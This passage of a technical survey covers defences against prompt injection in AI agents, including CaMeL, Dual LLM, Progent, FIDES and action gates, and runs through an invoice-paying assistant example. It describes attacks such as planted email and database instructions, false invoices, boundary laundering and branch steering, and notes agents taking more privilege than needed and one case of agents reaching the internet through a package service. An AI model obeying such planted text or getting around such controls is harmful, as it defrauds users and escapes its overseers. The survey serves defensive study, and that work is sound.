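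Claude Opus 4.7 had the best combined result. It chose exactly the right skill in 54.8% of cases and exactly the right tools in 26.1%, and multiplying the two gives 14.3%. Li and Zhao's claim that models keep to least privilege from start to finish in under 15% of requests comes from this figure. But the two tests used different requests, so no model was tested on a request from start to finish. Li and colleagues call the product an optimistic upper bound, which is true only if success on one step doesn't make success on the other more likely. If the same requests are easy at both steps, the real figure would be higher.

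Overly cautious answers also count as failures in the 14.3% figure. In the tool test, about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.7's answers stayed within the limits but left out a tool it needed. Multiplying the rates at which it avoided excess privilege gives about 34%. Even that may be too low, because a harmless tool counts as excessive if it is outside the minimum set. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that models often choose more authority than they need, but the 15% figure overstates how often they do so.

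Li and colleagues conclude that it is unsafe to rely on a model's reading of its instructions to enforce permissions. But they never told the models in the skill test to choose the least privileged option. Doing so might help, since a single explicit sentence made a large difference in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests of outside messages. Designers could also make narrow tools as easy to use as broad ones, or have the assistant ask for the missing folder or account.

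### Reading a model's instructions from its activations

If an assistant is about to pay from the wrong account, it would help to know whether it missed the user's limit or noticed it and ignored it. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, try to recover the instructions a model has received from its activations. The system works in three steps:

1. The model generates a response, and software records the activations for the last 128 tokens at one of the middle layers.
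2. A small trained component converts these numbers into a form that the model can take as input.
3. A version of the same model with some additional trained weights uses this input to write a list of instructions.

During training, another model rewards each list for including real instructions and penalises it for including false ones. On Qwen3.5-9B, PRISM recovered 76.7% of instructions on average, and 2.0% of the items it listed had no support in the prompt or response. It found 84.4% of hidden objectives, such as a secret order to promote a product, and 67.6% of injected instructions. GPT-5.5, which received only the text of the response, found 55.6% of the hidden objectives and 53.6% of the injected instructions. The activations therefore contain information that a reader of the response would miss, but PRISM still missed about a third of the injected instructions.

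PRISM recovers the instructions a model was given, which may not be the ones it follows. In one test the model refused all 1,500 harmful requests, and PRISM still recovered 61.5% of the harmful instructions. An operator who blocked every response for which PRISM listed a harmful instruction would also block responses from models that had correctly ignored it. PRISM might also list "pay only from the company account" while the assistant pays from another. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and plan to label which instructions a model follows. They have tested PRISM only on single responses from models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and they expect it to do worse when the relevant instruction lies far back in a long task.

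## Fixing a plan and permissions before untrusted text is read

An assistant can interpret the user's request before it opens any email, and record the result in a form that ordinary software can enforce. A later email may still mislead a model, but it can't change what the software accepts as the user's request. This is the strongest way to enforce safety at the interpretation step, and it works even if the models follow every injected instruction they process.

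### Keeping the planning model away from the emails

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the assistant between two language models. The *privileged* model receives the user's request and can use tools, while the *quarantined* model processes untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software called the *controller* passes work between them and stores results under names such as $VAR1.

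Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email.

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. It then asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model handles only the names. An instruction in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which controls the tools. Willison's one exception is that the privileged model may receive an answer, such as a category, that software has checked against a fixed list.

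He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. The design also treats everything the user enters as trusted, including a stranger's document that the user pastes in.

Willison learned of another gap in the pattern only two years later. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it with the example of a user who asks the assistant to send Bob a document. Bob's address is in some meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to extract it. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, that model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there. The assistant takes the steps the user wanted but uses one wrong value, as it does when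 it pays an invoice into a false bank account.

### The invoice request as a program

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind that Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, addresses this gap. Its privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. For "Pay the invoices in my inbox that fall due this week", the program might look like this:

```
emails = search_inbox("invoice")
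for email in emails:
    bill = ask_quarantined(email, "Extract account, amount, due date")
    if is_this_week(bill.due_date):
        make_payment(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

The model writes these lines from the user's sentence and the tool descriptions, before the assistant opens any email. An interpreter then runs them and makes the tool calls.

If the search returns the email that asks for a contract, the quarantined model processes it and may attempt to follow the request, but it can return only an account, an amount and a date. The program contains no call that forwards a file, and the email cannot add one.

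The program still pays the false invoice, because the quarantined model correctly extracts the attacker's account number and the due date falls in this week. The attacker can also influence how many payments the program makes. The loop runs once for each email, so five false invoices could produce five payments.

To stop this, CaMeL labels every value with *capabilities*, which record where the value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from an email carries the email's labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

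It is hard to choose a policy that stops the false invoice but lets the others through. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that blocks a payment if either the recipient or the amount derives from untrusted data. This would stop every invoice, since all the amounts come from emails. Willison's example for outgoing email suggests a more practical rule, under which the assistant pays if the account is on the user's list of known suppliers and otherwise asks the user. The assistant would then ask about the false account, but also about each new supplier, and a user who has approved many such requests may approve the false one too. CaMeL's developers list this *user fatigue* among the system's limitations, along with the work of writing and maintaining policies.

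### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the guarantee in two parts. The first is *control-flow integrity*, which means that the system always stays within a *control-flow plan* determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. This plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools the system calls and in what order, given the values that earlier calls return. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's branches the system takes, but cannot add a branch. The second part is that the system enforces its policy on every tool call.

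This guarantee holds only if the user's request and the system prompt are trustworthy, the labels are correct, and the interpreter has no exploitable errors. It doesn't require either model to resist prompt injection. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the plan is what the user wanted or whether the text the assistant shows the user is true.

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by other researchers support this for security, but much less for usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports running CaMeL's released code on the benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack present. SecureClaw, which lets the agent choose its steps as it goes, completed 59. The test came from a competitor and needed an adapter to connect CaMeL to the benchmark, so a carefully tuned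 version might do better.

Attacks that adapt to the defence have not done much better. In *AutoDojo*, such attacks mostly succeeded less than 5% of the time against CaMeL and against DRIFT, a defence in which a model writes policies for the agent.

CaMeL's policies may account for much of its protection and much of the drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. On a model called MiMo-v2.5, 138 of the 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the checks off. No attack succeeded with them on, but the share of tasks completed fell sharply. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a different set of tasks, only 0.2% of attacks succeeded. The protection a fixed plan provides alone therefore depends heavily on whether the attacks need a new action or only a false value.

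Separating the models also benefits privacy. Extracting an amount from an email is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that provides the planning model would then never receive the emails.

### When one protected agent instructs another

A system can lose control-flow integrity even if each of its agents has it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, all running on GPT-5.2, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. One agent queried a database, another sent notifications, and an orchestrator assigned their tasks. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

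The orchestrator and the database agent ran the same programs as without the attack. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into the sentence it sent to the notification agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's request. The notification agent's planning model therefore received the planted instruction as trusted text. It wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and then emailed it to the attacker.

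Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. It resembles the attacks by He and colleagues in which the harness passed a stranger's text to a second agent as a user message. Peters-Gill and colleagues also show that, under a mild assumption about what the agents can do, every hierarchy of two or more such agents violates control-flow integrity if any tool returns untrusted data.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. The notification agent's planning model would receive the instruction to send a summary, while the summary itself stayed in a variable the model couldn't read. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the loss was modest with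 the strongest models.

### What simpler designs give up

A developer can often get similar protection more simply than with CaMeL by building an agent that does less. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns, all designed so that untrusted text an agent has taken in cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each pattern gives up some of an agent's flexibility.

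| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Responding to what an action returns | Influence the choice among listed actions, if the request itself contains the attack |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before reading data | Adding or changing steps later | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
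| Map-reduce | A separate model processes each document and returns a restricted answer | Free use of the documents' text | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted results only by name | Planning that depends on their content | Supply false values |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Steps that nobody can foresee | Supply false values, unless a policy blocks them |
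| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Details of the request that the reply might need | Influence the reply through the retrieved data |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with a task close to the invoice example, in which an agent finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model checks each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. At most, a malicious file is wrongly counted as an invoice, and the file's author could have achieved the same result by submitting a real one. The pattern works well here because the agent only needs a yes or no from each file. An agent that pays invoices also needs an account and an amount, and restricting their format cannot establish that they are genuine.

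Context minimisation is meant to defend against attacks in the user's own message. For example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and includes an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query, and the software then deletes the message, including the instruction, before the model writes the quote.

All six patterns are for developers. As Willison points out, they don't protect people who themselves connect an assistant to a mix of tools from different sources.

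### Fixing permissions instead of steps

A program fixes every step in advance. A looser approach fixes only the permissions and lets the agent choose its steps within them. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) present one such system, Conseca, in *Contextual Agent Security*. For each request, a language model writes a policy, and ordinary software checks every proposed action against it.

The model that writes the policy receives the request, the tool documentation and any context the developer has declared trustworthy. In the prototype, the trusted context included email addresses, file names and the date, but not the contents of emails. For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, what the arguments must look like and why. The conditions on arguments are *regular expressions*, patterns that text either matches or doesn't.

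In one example from the paper, a user named Alice makes the request "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent". The resulting policy forbids deleting emails. It allows sending them only from Alice to addresses at her company, and only if the subject contains the word "urgent". Alice asked for a judgement about urgency, but the policy only checks for a word, so it would block a reply to an email about a failed server if the reply kept the original subject, "Server down".

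Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 tasks with files and emails, five times each. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email asking for messages about security problems to be forwarded to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. They tested only one kind of attack, used invented data, and describe the results as preliminary.

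Permissions fixed at the start can be too narrow for tasks that turn out to need more, or broader than necessary once the agent knows the details. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change during a task and use software to control how. A model writes the first policy from the request and the list of tools. The software blocks any tool call that no rule allows. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose a new policy. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. The new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

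*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The new policy must allow nothing that the old one forbade. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks this for every possible combination of arguments. A policy that removes ten permissions and adds one fails the check and needs approval, either from a person or under a rule set in advance.

Suppose the first policy for the invoice task allows the assistant to search the inbox and pay any account. If the contract email leads the model to propose adding permission to forward files, the solver detects the expansion and the approver can refuse it. The false invoice is harder to stop. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the agent gets the user's Slack name from a tool, and the model narrows the policy to allow messages only to that name. If the model relied on the false invoice, it could similarly narrow "any account" to the attacker's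 account. The solver would accept this change because the new policy allows fewer payments than the old one. Progent guarantees that permissions cannot grow without approval, but not that the remaining permissions are correct. Shi and colleagues treat attacks that need no more authority than the task as out of scope.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 39.9% with no defence and 2.5% with the first policy alone. Letting the policy change lowered it to 1.0%, even though the approver in that test accepted every expansion. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have little to do after the first policy. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the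 tools the task needed.

Progent did somewhat worse in SecureClaw's comparison, where at least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded, or about 3%. But it completed 59 of the 97 tasks, twice as many as CaMeL. So fixing permissions instead of steps seems to preserve much more of the agent's usefulness, though with a weaker guarantee.

In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), a model chooses the policy once, from the user's instruction, and nothing the agent later reads can change it. The model is told to exclude anything the task doesn't clearly justify. Software applies the policy while the agent's model is generating its output. *Environment Steering* (2026) has a model write rules about where data may go. For a request to summarise a patient's recent visit, one rule prevents the final answer from mentioning other patients. The researchers checked the generated rules by hand, but acknowledge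 that some may still be too strict or too loose.

### How often the rules are wrong

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying on a correct policy and notes that people who write policies by hand also make mistakes. Attack success rates don't show how common such mistakes are, because a policy that allows too much raises the rate only if one of the test's attacks uses the extra permissions.

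The most direct measurements come from a related task, translating an organisation's written access rules into code. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had a language model translate 372 such rules. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the results were correct. The rate rose to 50.3% when software split each rule into parts, such as who may do what under which condition, and then tested and repaired the code. To count as correct, code had to pass a style checker as well as work, so some of the failures may have been harmless.

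Other failures would have given people access they shouldn't have. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe four kinds:

- The code contains no active rule for something the text forbids.
- The code omits a condition, such as "for their team".
- A particular person becomes a whole group, so that "the assigned nurse" means any nurse.
- Requests that no rule covers may go through, because the code doesn't refuse them by default.

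With the single prompt, 62.5% of prohibitions were wrong, and 60% of the rules that depended on ownership lacked that condition. The longer process got all the ownership conditions right but still got one prohibition in eight wrong. If a model similarly left the condition "that fall due this week" out of the invoice rule, the assistant would be allowed to pay every invoice in the inbox. These error rates may not apply to users' requests, which are usually shorter than an organisation's rules but less carefully worded.

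Even rules that users write themselves have to be interpreted. If a user says that the assistant must never delete anything, the software must identify which tools delete things. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a model that labels tools by the kinds of action they perform. Of 120 tools, it identified the main action of 90.0%, but gave only 72.5% exactly the right set of labels. The system referred three tools to the user for review, so at least 30 with a wrong or incomplete set would have gone unnoticed. Matching keywords in the tools' descriptions gave only 43.3% exactly the right set.

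A second model can catch many errors in translating written policies into access rules. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model compared each rule with its source sentence and found 94.6% of 650 errors that the researchers had inserted, including wrong actors, wrong actions and permissions turned into prohibitions. However, the most common real error was failing to record a permission or duty as a rule at all, which left the model with nothing to compare. The researchers needed separate, fixed checks to find those cases.

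### A misreading that the software enforces

If the planning model misreads "this week" as running past Sunday, the program pays an invoice due next Tuesday. Every check passes because the payment matches the plan. A fixed plan can also make a misreading harder to correct. An ordinary agent that found an email from the user's accountant about a disputed invoice might stop and ask, but the program would pay the invoice because it has no step for handling disputes.

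The main reply is that a written plan can be checked before it does anything. Nikolaou and colleagues automate part of this. Their system, CaMeLoT, translates a CaMeL program into a *finite-state machine*, a map of all the states the program can pass through. It then checks rules against every possible path. A company might require confirmation before any payment:

AG(make_payment ⇒ confirmed)

AG means "in every state on every path". The invoice program has no confirmation step, so it would fail the check before the assistant opened any email. CaMeLoT would return a path that breaks the rule and prompt the planning model to repair the program. CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a forbidden step near the end of a long plan would stop the task after most of the work was done. CaMeLoT can also require that something eventually happens, for example that a security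 team closes every incident it opens. Its map simplifies loops by assuming that they can run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

This catches plans that break a written rule, but the misread date doesn't break one. CaMeLoT can also use a model to derive rules from the user's request, but a model that misunderstands "this week" when it writes the program may misunderstand it again when it writes the rule, and the program would then satisfy the rule. A user could find the error by reading the plan if the assistant presented it in ordinary language with the actual dates. The assistant could also prevent the error by asking the user what "this week" means before it writes the plan.

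### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

An assistant cannot fully plan some requests in advance. If a user asks it to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, the right actions depend on the email's contents. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this a fundamental limitation of Conseca, because the model that writes the policy never receives the email.

*The LLMbda Calculus* describes giving CaMeL the task of reading a file and following its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a case for each tool, so the file's contents determined which tool the program called next. With policy checks off, two attacks succeeded this way. Control-flow integrity, as Peters-Gill and colleagues define it, was arguably intact because every branch was in the program before it opened the file, but keeping to a plan gives no protection if the plan allows everything. CaMeL's developers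 consider a similar case, in which a document directs a payment, to be outside what their system is meant to prevent.

Progent handles these tasks by expanding the permissions as the agent works. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks the agent to do what an email from Alice says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Once the agent has found it, the model proposes adding the tools that her instructions require, and the approver decides. The user has to judge each expansion, but grants or refuses specific permissions instead of reviewing every action.

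Agents that operate a computer through its screen have this problem in nearly every task, because they usually look at the screen after each click to decide what to do next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planning model write a program with a branch for each screen state it predicts. A quarantined model that can process images answers questions about the screen, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter uses the answers to choose among the branches.

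The programs become long, averaging 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52, 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half of the steps are alternatives that a given run never uses. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, leading models kept up to 57% of their usual performance, and some smaller models improved by up to 19%. The scores count a task as completed if at least one of a set number of attempts succeeds, so a user who gets only one attempt could see worse results. The results still show that agents can work from fixed plans in a setting where planning ahead looked impossible.

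An attacker can no longer add actions, but can influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In one attack, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. The plan already includes a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicks the fake one and lands on the attacker's website. CaMeL's policies offer little help because they depend on knowing what an action will do. A payment tool always makes payments, but a click on the screen might close a window or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and getting a second model's opinion. They also designed attacks to defeat each check, and expect any such defence to reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

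Another option is to let the system write a new plan when the old one fails. *Kaer* (2026) presents a secure way to do this in systems of several agents, where an orchestrator can repeat a step, give it to a different agent or insert a new step. The researchers found no suitable benchmark, because tests of ability contain no attacks and tests of security don't require replanning. They built one with 14 tasks that require replanning and 14 attacks that target it. In one task, the agent has to run an experiment described in a file but discovers that the data is available only on the web. AgentDojo has no tasks designed to force replanning, so results on it may understate how often a fixed plan would fail in less predictable work.

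Replanning also brings back part of the original risk. Suppose a genuine supplier sends an email that leaves out the amount and says the invoice is on its website. The program has no step for opening a website, so a new plan would have to add one in response to untrusted text. An attacker can send the same email with a link to a different site. The system needs a way to decide which emails may change the plan, such as checking a list of approved sites or asking the user.

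## Checking each proposed action against what is admissible

When an agent rewrites its plan partway through a task, the new plan may reflect an attacker's text. An action gate is software that checks each step just before it takes effect, so the agent can choose its steps as it goes without safety depending on the plan. An *admissible action* is one that the rules in force allow in the current state. A payment that was admissible on Monday can be inadmissible on Tuesday if the assistant has spent the week's budget by then.

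### Propose, decide, execute

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe a gate that accepts only actions from a fixed vocabulary. They call the vocabulary and its rules a *finite action calculus*, which has four parts:

*F* = (*A*, *T*, *P*, σ)

- *A* is a finite set of action types, such as reading a document or sending an email.
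- *T* gives the type of each parameter. For an invoice assistant, the amount would be a number and the payee an entry in a list.
- *P* is a set of policy predicates, conditions that are either true or false of a proposed action.
- σ is the function that decides. It takes the action, its parameters and the context, such as the user's identity and the source of the data, and returns "allow" or "deny". The same inputs always produce the same decision.

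The gate works in three phases:

1. **Propose.** The model outputs a structured proposal, for instance to pay $400 to a supplier called Harlow at a certain account.
2. **Decide.** A checker that contains no language model evaluates σ.
3. **Execute.** If the decision is "allow", trusted software turns the proposal into a real tool call. The model never calls a sensitive tool directly.

For this design, Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem that if the software implements σ correctly and every action passes through it, no model output can cause an action that is outside *A* or that σ denies. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, which largely restate the requirements for a reference monitor. Engineers can still use the theorem to decide where to look for faults, which could be in the rules, in the software that applies them or in any way for actions to bypass that software.

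One of the example rules is weaker than it looks because it checks only the most recent input. If that input was untrusted, the gate denies access to confidential files unless the user confirms it. If the assistant opens a hostile email and then looks something up in the user's own calendar, the most recent input is trusted and the rule no longer applies, even though the attacker's text is still in the model's context.

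A fixed vocabulary also suits some agents better than others. An invoice assistant may need only a few types of action, but a programming agent often runs commands it has just written. If "run this command" were an action type, σ would have to determine what any command might do. Bhattarai and Vu accept that their design cannot include such free-form execution.

### Soundness, transparency and lost utility

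Many rules depend on what the agent has already done. A limit of $500 a day, for example, cannot be enforced by looking at one payment alone. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, therefore defines a gate as a function of three inputs:

*g*(*h*, *a*, *s*) ∈ {allow, block, substitute *a*′}

Here *h* is the history of actions that have taken effect, *a* is the proposed action and *s* is a list of scores from *judges*. A judge is a program or model that estimates whether a condition holds, such as whether an email contains personal data. The gate can also replace *a* with a different action, *a*′.

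Ray then defines what a good gate should do:

- A gate is *sound* if the actions that take effect never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes.
- A gate is *transparent* if it never blocks or changes anything when all the agent's proposals comply with the policy.
- The *utility loss* is the probability that the gate blocks or changes a proposal that complies:

*U*(*g*) = P(*g* alters *a* | *a* complies)

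If an assistant proposes 200 compliant payments and the gate blocks six of them, the estimated utility loss is 3%. A gate that blocks everything is sound but has a utility loss of 100%, while one that allows everything is transparent but prevents no violations.

Ray's own example is an assistant with three rules. It must not email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list, must not send any recipient more than a fixed total in a day, and must send nothing after the user revokes its access. Software can check the last two exactly. For the daily limit, it keeps a running total for each recipient and allows a payment *v* only if

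spent today + *v* ≤ limit

With a limit of $500, it would allow one payment of $300 to Harlow and block a second on the same day. The first rule is harder because somebody or something has to judge whether a text contains personal data, and that judgement can be wrong.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

Ray's first theorem covers the ideal case, in which the gate can check every condition without error. A gate can then be both sound and transparent for a policy exactly when every violation shows up after a finite number of actions and the gate can recognise it from the history. Computer scientists call a policy that meets the first requirement a *safety property*, which requires that some bad thing never happens.

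"Never exceed the daily limit" is a safety property, because the payment that exceeds it completes the violation. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not, and no gate can enforce it:

1. The agent proposes a payment. A transparent gate has to allow it, because the agent may go on to send the confirmation, and the whole sequence would then comply.
2. The payment takes effect, and nobody can reverse it.
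3. The agent never sends the confirmation. However long the gate waits, the history does not contain a violation, since the confirmation could still come next.

Designers can sometimes substitute a rule that a gate can enforce, such as "no payment before the user confirms it". They can also have the software queue each payment until the confirmation arrives. That works only if the payment can wait, so it would not help with a message telling the supplier that the money has been sent. CaMeLoT can check requirements about what must eventually happen because it analyses a complete program in advance, whereas a gate has only the history so far.

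This limit was known long before language-model agents. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms, such as firewalls and reference monitors, that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule. These mechanisms have no information about what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances, and Schneider concluded that they can enforce only safety properties, such as rules about who may access which file. They can't guarantee, for example, that a customer who pays will receive the service.

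A monitor cannot exactly enforce a rule against leaking information. An email reveals a secret if its text would have been different had the secret been different, and a monitor cannot make that comparison because it observes only one run of the program. It can enforce a stricter rule instead, but that rule also blocks some harmless messages.

Schneider represents an example rule, "no sending after reading a file", with two states. The program starts in the first state, where it may do anything. Reading a file moves it to the second, where the monitor stops any attempt to send. A rule like this covers only the operations its designers have classified as sending, and Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find. OpenAI's agents found such a way in July 2026, when they reached the internet through a service meant for downloading software packages.

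A monitor cannot enforce even some safety properties, such as "nobody waits more than ten minutes", because it cannot stop time from passing. For the same reason, no gate can ensure that the assistant pays an invoice by its due date. A gate can block wrong payments, but the agent has to propose the right ones.

People who write rules also need to know whether a rule can ever block anything, since one that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every set of rules if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. If counters can only go up and rules only compare each one with a fixed number, a program can always find the answer, though it may take a long time. This restricted language still covers spending limits, quotas and the withdrawal of permission.

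### Shields that look ahead

Ray treats his gate as a descendant of *shields*, which researchers developed for reinforcement learning. An agent that learns by trial and error may try dangerous actions before it has learned to avoid them. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) survey shields that prevent this in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*. A *post-shield* replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. A *pre-shield* removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Leaving the file-forwarding tool out of the invoice assistant's list of tools would have a similar effect.

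To build a shield, software combines a safety rule with a model of how the environment can respond. It treats the combination as a game between the agent and the environment, and finds every action that leaves the agent able to keep following the rule, whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly these actions.

A shield can therefore block an action that breaks no rule when the agent takes it. Suppose an account holds $1,000 and must never be overdrawn, and the bank will collect an $800 direct debit on Friday. On Wednesday the assistant proposes to pay a $300 bill. A gate that checks only the present balance would allow the payment, because it would leave $700. The debit, which the gate can't control, would then overdraw the account by $100. A shield whose model includes the debit would block the payment on Wednesday.

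The guarantee depends on the model containing everything relevant to safety. Researchers have computed shields for 31 Atari games, looking a limited number of steps ahead, but games have fixed rules, unlike an inbox. Where outcomes are uncertain, a *probabilistic shield* blocks any action whose chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. As Könighofer and colleagues explain, this lets designers trade some safety for performance, but safety is then highly probable rather than guaranteed.

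### Labels that follow the data

A gate can apply better rules if it has a record of where the values in a proposed action came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to every piece of data. The *integrity* label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the *confidentiality* label lists who may read it.

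When the agent combines data, the software combines the labels. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. The permitted readers are those on both lists:

{*A*, *B*, *C*} ∩ {*B*, *C*, *D*} = {*B*, *C*}

The gate checks the labels before each tool call. One rule allows a consequential action only if the call and its arguments are trusted. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Under the second rule, the assistant could not forward the contract to an outside address, even if the model had followed the email's instruction to do so.

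The first rule closes the gap in Bhattarai and Vu's rule about the most recent input, but in a simple agent it would stop almost all useful work. A conversation's label combines the labels of all its messages, so one email makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the gate then blocks every later payment.

FIDES largely avoids that drawback by storing untrusted results under variable names, as the Dual LLM pattern does. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) groups it with CaMeL for this reason. But FIDES hides a result only if including it would make the conversation's label more restrictive, so the planning model still receives trusted results in full. The decision to call a tool can then be trusted even if some of the tool's arguments are not, and the policy can treat each argument differently. For an invoice, the policy could require the account number to come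 from a trusted list but let the amount come from the email, up to a limit.

If the planning model needs information from a hidden email, it can query a quarantined model. FIDES restricts the form of the answer and records that form in the label, because a yes or no carries at most one bit of information while free text can carry a new instruction. A policy may accept a yes or no derived from untrusted data and reject free text. However, even a yes or no can do harm if it determines whether to make a payment.

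Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. With suitable policies, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so hiding the data is not enough on its own. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a simple agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

FIDES prevents the agent from copying secret data to the wrong place, but it does not prevent every leak. If the agent reads a confidential budget and then chooses between two tools based on its contents, anyone who can observe the choice learns something about the budget. Costa and colleagues accept this limit. Preventing such leaks would in effect forbid the agent to use any tool with publicly visible effects after it had read anything secret.

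### A decision table for the invoices

The invoice assistant's gate can use a small table as its policy. Suppose the user lists suppliers with their bank accounts and sets a limit of $500 per supplier per day. The gate uses any account number in an email only to compare it with the list.

| Payee known | Amount within limit | Account unchanged | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Pay |
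| Yes | No | Yes | Ask the user to approve the amount |
| Yes | Yes | No | Hold, and confirm the account on a known phone number |
| Yes | No | No | Hold, confirm the account, then ask about the amount |
| No | Yes or no | Nothing to compare | Hold, and ask the user about the payee |

The contract email's request fails before the gate checks the table, because forwarding a file is not in the vocabulary for this task. The third row applies to the false invoice, so no money leaves the account until somebody has spoken to the supplier.

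Only one of the five rows leads straight to a payment, but the outcomes in the other four are more than simple refusals. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach to industrial plants, where a language model might advise operators during a fault. Under its draft framework, holding, verifying and escalating are valid actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. The framework also evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, since a model can correctly identify a cooling failure and still recommend a step that breaks procedure.

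Their checks are *non-compensatory*, meaning a good result on one cannot make up for failure on another. Likewise, in the invoice table, a correct amount from a familiar supplier does not make a changed account acceptable. A system that added up points for each condition might let such a payment through, and an attacker could aim for a high total.

The third row also has to delay some genuine payments, because a real change of account can look exactly like a fraud to the gate, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian described. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) give the general rule that a sound gate can accept a case only if every situation consistent with its observations is acceptable. One possible fraud is therefore enough to hold the payment. They also prove that a gate can accept every acceptable case and no others only if situations that need different decisions always look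 different to it, which is why the third row requires a phone call.

### Binding an approval to one exact action

A payment can pass the check and then change before the bank receives it. Alglave and Cousot give the example of a woman renewing her passport with an agent's help. The agent checks her draft and records that it is ready. She then edits a required field, but the agent's context still contains the record of the successful check, which applies only to the old draft.

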